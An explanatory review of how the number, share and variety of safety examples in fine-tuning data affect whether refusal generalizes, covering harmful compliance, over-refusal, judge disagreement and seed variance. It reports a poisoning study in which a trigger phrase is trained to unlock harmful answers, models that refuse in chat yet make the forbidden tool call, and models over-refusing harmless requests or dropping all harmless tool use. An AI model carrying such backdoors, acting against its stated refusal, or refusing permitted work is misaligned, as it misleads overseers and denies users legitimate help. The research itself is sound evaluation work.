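# How Much Coverage a Norm Needs in Fine-Tuning Data to Generalize

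## What coverage of a norm means and how to test whether the norm generalizes

A norm is a rule of conduct that developers want a language model to follow wherever it applies, such as refusing to help with serious harm or admitting ignorance instead of inventing an answer. Developers teach norms largely through norm examples, which are training examples that show or explain the norm (for refusal, also called safety examples). No set of examples can contain every situation in which a norm should hold, so developers depend on generalization, which is the model's application of the norm to inputs absent from its training data. Coverage is how much of the range of relevant situations the training data represent. It depends on the number of norm examples, their share of the training data, and how much they differ from one another.

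Suppose a team has 20,000 ordinary training examples, such as questions with helpful answers, texts with summaries, and working code. The team also wants the model to refuse dangerous requests, so it has to decide whether to add 100 refusals or 5,000. It also has to decide whether all of them should be refusals of plainly dangerous requests, or whether some examples should show the model helping with a request that only sounds dangerous. The model may not apply the norm to unfamiliar requests if the team adds too few examples, and it may start refusing harmless requests if the team adds too many, or too many of one kind.

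These examples usually enter late in a model's training. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, which gives it language and knowledge but no settled habits as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, the developer supplies requests paired with good responses and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scoring system grades them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

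Many of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the thin matrices B and A, leaving W unchanged. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, this reduces the number of trainable values from 16.8 million to about 131,000.

### Count, share and variety

"500 safety examples" is a count, while "2% safety data" is a share of the dataset. If the dataset has N distinct norm examples and G ordinary examples, the count is N and the share is N/(N+G).

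If a dataset has 500 refusals and 20,000 ordinary examples, the share of refusals is 500/20,500, or about 2.4%. If the team adds another 80,000 ordinary examples, the count of refusals is still 500 but the share drops to 0.5%. If the team instead cuts the ordinary data to 2,000 examples and holds the share at 2.4%, the count falls to 50.

Repetition makes both numbers harder to interpret. Training often takes several full passes through the data, called epochs. Over three epochs, the model sees 1,500 refusals, but only 500 are distinct, and their share stays at 2.4%. If the team instead shows each refusal three times per epoch and everything else once, the refusals' share rises to 7% without any new requests. A paper that reports "1,500 safety examples" or "7% safety data" could therefore be describing the same 500 requests.

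There is good evidence, in one special case, that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests except when a particular phrase accompanied them. They varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. How well the model learned the exception depended mainly on the number of examples of it, and their share of the data made little difference. But a fixed phrase is an unmistakable cue, and harmful requests have no such phrase in common, so the result may not carry over to refusal in general.

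*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complicated answer. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had found that a model can pass on its habits through unrelated output like this. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After fine-tuning on the combined set, 72% of responses to prompts mentioning Michael were in German, and none of the responses to other prompts were.

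Neither more training steps nor more lists could replace the added data. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, and training on twenty times as many Michael lists alone produced at most 4% German. When the researchers held the total at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% with a 30% share and disappeared at both ends of the range.

Their explanation is that the model cannot tell from the Michael lists alone whether the German habit belongs to the name or to the number task. Contrasting examples settle it. They put this into a simple regression model, in which the strength of the learned behavior is

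L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q·n₂))

Here n₁ is the number of examples of the behavior, n₂ is the number of contrasting examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the two kinds resemble each other. The constants a and c represent the influence of the original model. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and q = 1, 5,000 examples of the behavior alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 contrasting examples raises L to 0.76. Cutting both groups to a tenth of their size keeps the share the same but lowers L to 0.24. So in this model, neither the number of behavior examples nor their share of the data is enough by itself to predict the outcome.

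The kind of contrasting data also mattered. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all of it with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. This suggests that the "ordinary" examples in G are not equally useful, and that a harmless request resembling a forbidden one may matter more than an unrelated summary. However, the evidence comes from small models learning peculiar habits, and a norm such as refusal may generalize differently.

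Variety is harder to quantify, since it includes the topics, wording and format of the requests as well as the responses. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained models on refusals of 80 different harmful requests but used only eight short refusal texts, so the requests were much more varied than the responses. Rewording can also inflate N. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues made 600 training examples from 208 old bird names by rephrasing the request, so the extra examples added no new birds.

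### Testing at increasing distances from the training data

Near generalization means that the norm holds on new inputs resembling the training examples. Far generalization means that it holds on new topics, formats or settings. It helps to arrange tests as a ladder, each rung further from what the model saw. If the team's refusals all concern fake emails from banks, the ladder might look like this:

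| What changes | A request to refuse | A similar request to fulfil |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same fake email, requested in different words | How to recognize a fake bank email |
| Topic | Help with secretly tracking a former partner's phone | Help with checking one's own phone for tracking software |
| Format | A short story that contains the fake email, ready to copy | A short story about a swindler who writes such emails |
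| Setting | An instruction to send the fake email, given to a model with access to a mail program | An instruction to the same model to send customers a genuine notice |

Only the first row tests near generalization. A model that passes it but fails the second has learned something about bank emails but little about harm. Developers must also keep the test requests out of the training data. The risk of leakage arises again when they train on written scenarios and reasons.

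The last row has become pressing because many models now act as agents, using software tools to fetch pages, send messages or change records. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models and found cases in all of them where the model refused a request in text but made the forbidden tool call anyway.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often refusal fails to carry over from chat to tool use by giving five models matched requests in plain chat and again with tools available. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when it had tools, depending on the model. The 10% is weak evidence of safety because that model, Command R 7B, called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named particular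 tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) extends the finding to models that control robots, but uses only one wording per task and few trials per condition.

Those studies tested finished models, which makes it hard to connect a failure with any property of the training mix. Nawal and colleagues controlled the mix by fine-tuning seven models on the 80 plain-text refusals and 80 harmless instructions with answers, none of which involved tools. They then gave each model a web-retrieval tool and 296 harmful requests that it had not seen in training. The proportion of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell from 89.9% to 28.4% in Mistral-Nemo-12B, from 84.5% to 29.7% in Hermes-3, and from 70.3% to 50.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. All three still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. A norm taught in text can therefore carry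 over to a new setting from a small number of examples, although a good deal of unsafe behavior remained and the researchers trained each model only once.

### Pairing every test with permitted requests

Two other models in that experiment, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, made no harmful calls after training. They would have ranked best of the seven on a test with only harmful requests. But their tool use on harmless requests also fell to zero, from 100% and 95.3% before training.

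So every rung of the ladder needs two measurements. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the percentage of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. The over-refusal rate is the percentage of permitted requests that it refuses, often because they resemble forbidden ones. The two rates come from different sets of prompts, so they need not add up to any fixed total. Subtracting the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 100% doesn't necessarily give the harmful compliance rate either, because a model can answer a harmful prompt safely, for instance by correcting a false premise in it.

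Studies disagree on whether models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more permitted ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation between compliance with harmful prompts and refusal of permitted ones across 21 models (r = −0.032). Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of permitted prompts on one benchmark and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. *SSP-Bench* (2026), however, reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between safety scores and over-refusal. The Qwen 3.5 models it tested scored 98–99% on safety but complied with only 78–84% of permitted borderline prompts. Different models and prompts may account for the disagreement. Either way, a team has to run both tests. If the rates move together, a model that has learned to refuse more harmful prompts may also refuse more harmless ones, and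 if they don't, the team can't estimate one rate from the other.

Permitted test requests should be difficult. Nearly any model will agree to summarize a recipe, so that request wouldn't show whether a model refuses too much. A better one is "How do I kill a Python process?", an ordinary programming question that Llama-2 refused in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes 580 prompts in 12 types. Each type includes safe requests that contain alarming words and unsafe ones for comparison. For some types, the unsafe version is the safe request with whatever made it safe removed or changed. These pairs are useful because a model that reacts only to the alarming words will treat both versions alike.

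The pairing has to happen separately at each rung. Half of the examples in Nawal and colleagues' training mix were harmless, but harmless tool use still collapsed. Testing for over-refusal only in chat could have missed this.

### How test results mislead

Test sets run to hundreds or thousands of responses, so researchers usually have another language model grade them. These automated judges agree well on what a refusal looks like but much less on what counts as harm. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different model families, whose estimates of over-refusal correlated at 0.990 but whose estimates of harmful compliance correlated at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge estimated a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% and the other 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about partial or indirect help and answers with disclaimers. If a training mix teaches a model to add warnings, one judge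 might therefore record an improvement and another no change.

The measured harm rate also depends on the cut-off for counting a response as harmful. Nawal and colleagues had a judge score responses from 1 to 5 and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. Among responses that followed a harmful tool call, the average harm rate across their untrained models was 74.5%. A cut-off of 4 would have lowered that average to 59.5%, and the rate for Llama-3.2-3B from 51.1% to 17.9%.

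Responses also vary by chance, because a model normally picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, and higher values make less probable words more likely. A random seed fixes the sequence of random choices. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and seed, and a judge classified each response as refusal, partial help or full compliance. The verdict changed at least once for 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, it changed for 5–12% of prompts, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge.

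For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more above that. The choice of judge also affected the results, as the same model's responses changed verdict on 32% of prompts under one judge and 27.3% under another.

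Small test sets create a different illusion, that of the perfect score. Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

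p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures on n test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A perfect score on 100 prompts is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. With 1,000 prompts the bound is about 0.3%, which would still mean as many as 3,000 failures in a million harmful requests. The same calculation applies to over-refusal. The bound is looser when results are broken down by prompt type, because each type has fewer prompts. With 20 unsafe prompts of each type, even a perfect score cannot rule out a failure rate of about 14% on any one type (calculated exactly, because 3/n is slightly too high when n is this small).

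The bound depends on the tests being independent. A thousand tests made by rewording 100 requests ten times each may provide little more evidence than 100 tests if the rewordings tend to succeed or fail together. Sampling ten responses to one prompt improves the estimate for that prompt but doesn't widen the range of prompts tested. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, so a thousand correct refusals in chat don't limit how often the model might fail when using tools.

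All of this concerns measuring a single finished model. Retraining the model on the same data can change the result, because the seed also affects things like the order of the examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, using 150 checkpoints, or copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, with LoRA on two general instruction datasets of 14,624 examples, after removing the safety-related questions. They trained every combination with five seeds for five epochs and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. Further runs used answers that the Llama model had written itself. They tested each checkpoint on 440 unsafe instructions in 44 categories and scored it by the fraction it fulfilled.

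In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on one dataset scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 of the 440 instructions. Every run used the same instructions, so the choice of test items cannot explain the difference. Repeated tests of a single checkpoint at temperature 0.7 also gave different scores, and these varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. Higher temperature raised the average score of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

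Fine-tuning on either dataset made both models substantially more compliant with unsafe instructions for every seed tested, and more epochs either raised the score further or left it at the higher level. The size of the effect varied with the seed, so a single run cannot measure it reliably. These were small models, and larger ones may vary less, though a separate study of 138 fine-tuned models also reports variation between seeds.

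The team with 20,000 ordinary examples might score 0.80 in one run with 200 refusals and 0.74 in one run with 500. That gap is smaller than the one Fraser and colleagues got by changing only the seed, so the team would need several runs of each mix before it could attribute the improvement to the extra 300 refusals.

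## How many examples, and what share of the mix, produce refusal of unseen requests

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) studied almost exactly the choice facing the team with 20,000 ordinary examples. It added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and tested each resulting model on unseen harmful requests. Meta ran a much larger version while developing its chat model, combining about 900,000 examples of helpful responses with up to 100,000 safety examples (*Llama 2*, 2023). *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) kept the number of refusals at 394 and varied the amount of ordinary conversation around them. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared mixes with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data in six languages.

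The exact numbers from these four experiments are out of date. LLaMA 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo are several generations old, and developers have since changed how they write safety examples and what kinds of models they train on them. Later work covers a wider range of amounts and adds reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained five reasoning models on only 1,000 safety examples, while *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used as few as eight. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) used between 100 and 63,094 preference pairs, each with a request, a better response and a worse one. The models in this later work are still fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

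| Experiment and model | Norm examples | Share | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues: LLaMA 7B | 100 to 2,000 | 0.5% to 9.1% | Malicious instructions; 50 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones | Less harm from 100, much less by 500 to 1,000; exaggerated refusals on over half of the safe prompts at 2,000 |
| *Llama 2*: pretrained Llama 2 | 0 to about 100,000 | 0% to 10% | Meta's safety and helpfulness prompts | Higher average safety score, fewer very unsafe responses, more false refusals |
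| Andriushchenko and Flammarion: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 394 | 2% to 30% | 50 new harmful requests in the past tense | Harmful compliance 24% at the lowest share, 0% to 2% above it; over-refusal 6% to 61% |
| Aakanksha and colleagues: Aya 23 8B | 0 or about 5,457 | 0%, 15%, 100% | Harmful prompts in six languages | Harmful responses down from 31.3% to 13.6% with the 15% mix |
| Wang and colleagues: five reasoning models | 1,000 | 100% | Four safety benchmarks | Safe responses up from 54% to 94% on average |
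| Jeung and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 to 80 | 10% to 100% | Harmful prompts from BeaverTails | Large gain at 8, then little change |
| Guan and colleagues: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 to 63,094 pairs | 100% | Harmful requests with instructions that discourage refusal | Harmful compliance down from 34.6% to 9.9% |

Each experiment used its own prompts and its own judge, so the percentages in one row are not comparable with those in another.

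### How the benefit grows with the amount

Bianchi and colleagues started from 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe response, usually a refusal. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA for four epochs, and used a separate model to rate how harmful the fine-tuned models' responses were, from 0 to 4.

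Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. The other two models showed similar patterns. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2 without safety examples and 77.1 with 2,000.

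With 2,000 safety examples, the model wrongly refused more than half of the 50 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", although it still answered ordinary instructions. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the mix contained too few harmless requests of this type, which a developer can add. For the team, going from 1,000 to 2,000 refusals could do more to increase over-refusal than to reduce harm.

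Meta trained six versions of the model with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its safety data, or from zero to about 100,000 examples, while keeping the helpfulness data fixed. It then scored their responses for safety and helpfulness using reward models, which predict how people would rate a response. The mean safety score rose with the amount of safety data, while the mean helpfulness score stayed about the same.

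Very unsafe responses also became gradually rarer as the safety data increased. Meta plotted the whole distribution of scores because a model that refuses 99 harmful requests and gives full instructions for the hundredth can still have an excellent mean score. A team that stops adding data when the average levels off may therefore stop too early to remove rare but serious failures. This evidence is limited because the scores come from Meta's own reward models, not from a direct count of harmful responses.

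False refusals also increased. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in Meta's helpfulness test. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts, which included a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of sweet. So in both experiments, false refusals were concentrated among harmless requests with alarming words.

Guan and colleagues provide the most detailed curve. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better response in each pair over the worse one. For a request x with better response y₊ and worse response y₋, the method minimizes

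−log σ(βm), where m = log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)]

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The margin m starts at zero and grows as the model shifts probability toward the better response. The constant β, which Guan and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to the margin.

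The researchers compared random samples of a public safety dataset with a filtered subset in which every request had one clearly safe and one clearly unsafe response. They then presented harmful requests along with instructions meant to stop the model from refusing. Harmful compliance changed as follows:

| Preference pairs | Original data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
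| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | not available |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | not available |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | not available |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | not available |

With the original data, each doubling from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs lowered the rate by between 3.5 and 5.2 percentage points. Each doubling takes twice as many new pairs as the one before, so the benefit per pair falls quickly. The rate fell by about one percentage point per thousand pairs added between 5,000 and 10,000, but by only a tenth of a point per thousand between 40,000 and 63,094.

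The loss function gives one reason to expect this. Each pair pushes on the margin m with strength β·σ(−βm), which starts at β/2 and falls to less than a tenth of that by the time βm reaches 3. New pairs that resemble ones the model has already learned therefore change it very little. Similarly, in supervised fine-tuning, an example that the model already reproduces with high probability produces only a small update.

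The flat start of the curve, where a hundred pairs did almost nothing, is harder to interpret, because 100 safety examples had a visible effect in the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues. Part of the difference could come from the number of training steps. With two epochs and batches of 256, 100 pairs allow two weight updates, compared with roughly 490 for 63,094 pairs. Bianchi and colleagues mixed their 100 examples into 20,000 others and trained for up to about 600 updates. The tests also differed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had already had safety training and complied with only 6.1% of harmful requests in plain form, so it had to learn from the additional pairs to refuse under pressure.

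These results look more like diminishing returns than a threshold, since harmful behavior falls over a wide range of amounts rather than suddenly at one. However, the amounts tested are too far apart to rule out a sharp change between them. Jeung and colleagues found most of the benefit at eight examples and little change up to 80, but reported no results between zero and eight. With the filtered data, harmful compliance fell from 12.8% to 0.3% between 2,000 and 5,406 pairs, and all the runs with 500 or more pairs used a single seed.

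### Holding the count constant while the share changes

In the experiments by Meta and by Bianchi and colleagues, the number and the share of safety examples rose together, so either could explain the improvement. Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the number fixed and varied the share. They rewrote 50 harmful requests into 394 past-tense versions and paired each with the same short refusal. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these refusals mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation. The amounts in the second column are calculated from the shares.

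| Share of refusals | Ordinary conversations | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

The harmful compliance figures cover past-tense versions of 50 requests that were not in the fine-tuning data (all 100 requests for the original model). The over-refusal figures cover 100 permitted requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. A 5% share produced nearly all of the reduction in harmful compliance. Raising the share to 30% did not clearly reduce it further and almost tripled over-refusal.

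The drop from 24% to 0% looks like a threshold between 2% and 5%. But the test gave the model 20 differently worded attempts at each request and counted the request as a failure if even one attempt produced an unsafe answer. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

With this formula, failure rates of 6.5%, 1.4% and 0.1% per attempt become about 74%, 25% and 2% per request. Much of the apparent sharp drop could come from the way the test adds up attempts. These rates are only an illustration, because some requests are harder to refuse than others and real attempts are therefore not equally likely to fail. A result of 0% on 50 requests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

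The share clearly mattered in this experiment, which seems to contradict the finding by Souly and colleagues that the count matters most when a model learns to react to a fixed phrase. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a team trains on N refusals and G ordinary examples for E epochs, with B examples in each batch. Training takes E(N + G)/B updates, and refusals make up an average of N/(N + G) of each batch. Their total contribution is the product of the two:

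E(N + G)/B × N/(N + G) = EN/B

G cancels out. Adding ordinary data makes refusals rarer in each batch but also adds batches, so the total push from the refusals stays the same. If ordinary examples have no effect on the response to a harmful request, only the count matters. But if each ordinary example also pushes the model slightly toward answering, the net push is roughly proportional to

N·r − G·h

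where r is the average push from a refusal and h is the average push in the opposite direction from an ordinary example.

For a fixed phrase that never appears in the ordinary data, h is probably close to zero. It is probably higher for past-tense questions, because ordinary conversations are likely to include many harmless ones with helpful answers. Reducing the number of ordinary conversations from 19,300 to 900 removes most of this pressure against refusing. The model then refuses more harmful requests and more permitted ones, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion found. This account is approximate because r and h change as the model learns, and it cannot explain Clarke and colleagues' finding that contrasting examples strengthened a habit.

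In the preference-pair experiment, Guan and colleagues used no ordinary data, so the pairs made up 100% of the mix throughout. Harmful compliance still fell from 34.6% to 9.9% as the number of pairs grew, so their share of the mix cannot explain the improvement. But adding pairs also added training steps, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of distinct examples either.

Aakanksha and colleagues also used roughly the same number of safety examples in two of their mixes. The 100% mix had 5,457 safety examples. The 15% mix had 35,457 examples in total, 30,000 of them ordinary if it contained the same safety set. The 0% mix had about 60,000 ordinary examples. The researchers treated the 100% mix as an upper limit for safety and expected it to damage general ability.

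The researchers regarded the 15% mix as the realistic choice. After supervised fine-tuning on it, the share of harmful responses fell from 31.3% to 13.6%, and the model won 67% of comparisons with the original model on ordinary prompts. Translation became somewhat worse, and they did not test for over-refusal. The safety set held fewer independent requests than its size suggests, because a language model had expanded it from 100 human-written prompts per language.

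These results mean that a recommendation such as "use 3% safety data" is incomplete without the number of refusal examples and a description of the ordinary data.

### When better examples replace more examples

In the preference experiment, harmful compliance was 0.3% after training on 5,406 filtered pairs, compared with 9.9% after training on 63,094 original pairs. This is strong evidence that the number of pairs is not a universal measure of coverage, particularly since the smaller set involved far fewer training steps.

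Wang and colleagues built their dataset on the same principle. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They gave each instruction, with a relevant safety policy, to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which wrote a chain of thought and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Of the 2,368 examples that received full marks on all three, the researchers selected 1,000, balanced across topics and sources.

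STAR-1 compares its 1,000 examples with SafeChain, an earlier dataset of 40,000 examples that also contain chains of thought. On a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 random SafeChain examples raised the proportion of safe responses from 45.4% to 67.1%. Using all 40,000 added only another 3.5 percentage points, for a total of 70.6%. The 1,000 STAR-1 examples produced 93.3% safe responses, 9.4 points more than the 83.9% from another 1,000 lower-scoring examples made by the same process.

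The two datasets differ in their requests as well as their responses, so comparing them gives results that are harder to interpret than the comparison within STAR-1. One of the four tests may also overlap with the training data, since some of its requests come from a competition that supplied some of the original STAR-1 instructions. The gains on the other tests were also large, so overlap is unlikely to explain the overall result. The high safety scores came with over-refusal. Two of the models refused about 31% of safe borderline prompts before the researchers added harmless variants of the training requests.

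Wang and colleagues removed the chain of thought from each example but kept the same 1,000 requests and answers. The rate of safe responses fell from 90.3% to 54.1% for the smallest reasoning model and from 94.6% to 89.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary chat models did slightly better without the reasoning. The number of examples needed therefore depends partly on whether their format suits the model.

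The choice of response also mattered in the multilingual experiment. Aakanksha and colleagues had two candidate responses for each prompt and asked GPT-4 which was better. Training on the preferred responses instead of the same number of random ones reduced harmful output by a further 7.4 percentage points with the 15% mix and 12.2 points with the 100% mix.

Jeung and colleagues used far fewer harmful prompts, only eight in one test, but they were teaching something much simpler than a refusal. They trained a reasoning model to begin its chain of thought with "Let's think about safety first" when it received a harmful request, and left the rest of the reasoning and the answer untrained. The eight prompts made up 10% of the training mix in a test of different ratios, and the rest were mathematics problems.

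The model already had much of the ability it needed, so it mainly had to learn from the examples when to use a phrase that set off safer reasoning. Inserting the phrase by hand, without any training, reduced the proportion of harmful responses on BeaverTails from 36.2% to 20.7%. After training on 40 harmful prompts and 40 mathematics problems, it was 7.7%.

The same small dataset reduced accuracy more when the phrase was itself a refusal. The researchers trained another version to begin with "I can't answer this question for safety reasons". Harmful responses fell to 2.0%, but accuracy on a mathematics test dropped from 90.4% to 75.8%, compared with 84.0% for the milder phrase. Jeung and colleagues' finding that the share made little difference may therefore depend on the phrase being harmless when it appears in the wrong place. It would be risky to conclude that eight refusals are enough,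 or that a mix of nothing but refusals is safe.

### Why the same amount passes one test and fails another

The same number of refusals about the same crimes can produce different results depending on how the training requests are worded. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" and others on equivalent instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. A mix of half questions and half instructions also produced safer responses than questions alone.

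A model's stated opinions were also a poor guide to whether it would refuse harmful requests. Models trained without safety examples usually gave safe answers when asked whether they agreed with a hateful claim, but they would still write an argument for it when told to. A test made up only of opinion questions would have made safety examples look unnecessary.

Adversarial requests are harder for a model to refuse than direct ones. After training on the mix of 80 examples, the model from Jeung and colleagues received a harmfulness score of zero on 60 direct requests. When another model repeatedly rewrote harmful requests to get past its defenses, 26.3% still succeeded, down from 95.0% before training. The examples helped considerably, but a developer who tested only direct requests might have missed the remaining weakness.

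The same training data can also work better on some topics than on others. Guan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,500 preference pairs covering many kinds of harm and tested it with instructions that discouraged refusal. Harmful compliance fell from 37.3% to 7.1% on the general test, but only from 61.2% to 24.9% on requests about cybercrime. If the target were 10%, 1,500 pairs would look sufficient on the general test but not for cybercrime.

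The starting model affects both harmful compliance and over-refusal. With the same 5,406 filtered pairs, harmful compliance under that kind of pressure fell to 0.3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.8% for Qwen2.5-14B. Over-refusal rose from 47.6% to 69.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B but fell slightly in Llama-3.1-8B, from 10.8% to 8.8%. Pretraining may also matter. Meta observed that models needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe when it had filtered their pretraining data less aggressively.

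Finally, the required amount depends on who judges the responses. Aakanksha and colleagues asked people to check a sample that GPT-4 had also graded. GPT-4 rated 30.8% of the original model's responses as harmful, and 11.2% after supervised fine-tuning on the 15% mix. The human annotators rated 56.7% and 25.6% as harmful. Both sets of ratings fell by more than half, but if the team had set a limit of 15% harmful responses, the same safety examples would have been enough only with GPT-4 as the judge.

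## How varied the examples must be

Suppose the team writes refusals of ten requests for fake bank emails and has a language model reword each request a hundred times. The team now has 1,000 norm examples, but 100 refusals on unrelated subjects might teach the model being fine-tuned more. Once that model had learned from some of the reworded requests, the rest would have almost no effect, and none would show it what to do when someone asks for help with stalking or poisoning.

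### How likely a rare situation is to be missing

Teams often draw examples at random from a source such as a log of user requests. Let p be the fraction of the source that belongs to one kind of situation. A single random example is of some other kind with probability 1 − p, so the chance that N independent examples all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 0.1% and the team draws 500 examples, the chance of missing that kind is about 61%. With 5,000 examples it falls to 0.7%, but the team can still expect only five examples of that kind, with a 44% chance of getting fewer. The team needs about 3/p examples, which here is 3,000, for a 95% chance of getting at least one.

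The problem grows when there are many rare kinds. Suppose 100 kinds of harmful request each make up 0.1% of the source. On average, 500 random examples would miss 61 of them. Even 5,000 examples would miss at least one about half the time.

Rewording requests does not increase N, because N counts independent examples. If the team draws 500 requests and rewords each ten times, it has 5,000 examples but still a 61% chance of missing a kind of request that makes up 0.1% of the source. For a kind that makes up 5%, 1,000 examples reworded from ten random requests have a 60% chance of missing it, while 100 separately drawn requests have a 0.6% chance.

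Sampling by category changes these odds. If the team lists 50 kinds of harmful request and takes ten examples of each, its 500 examples will include every kind on the list. A kind that makes up 0.1% of the source gets ten examples, compared with an average of half an example under random sampling. Common kinds get fewer examples as a result. One that makes up 20% of the source drops from about 100 to ten.

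The list of categories also has to be thorough, because a category left off it isn't guaranteed any examples. The same formula applies within each category, so a variant that makes up a tenth of its category has a 35% chance of being absent from ten random examples.

### Two theories of variety

The formula gives the chance that an example is present, but not how much the model learns from it. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) approach that question in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* by dividing all possible responses into blocks. Two responses belong to the same block if they are equivalent under the developer's standard, so every acceptable refusal of a bomb-making request could be in one block and every harmful answer in another.

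Let Q be the prompt, Y the response, [Y] the block that contains it, and S the training signal. I(A; B | C) is the number of bits by which B reduces uncertainty about A when C is already known. Then

I(Y; S | Q) = I([Y]; S | Q) + I(Y; S | [Y], Q)

The first term on the right is information about which block is correct, such as whether to refuse. The second is information about which response to choose within that block, such as the exact wording of the refusal. If 1,024 refusals are equally acceptable and equally likely, specifying one of them takes ten bits, while choosing between refusing and complying takes at most one.

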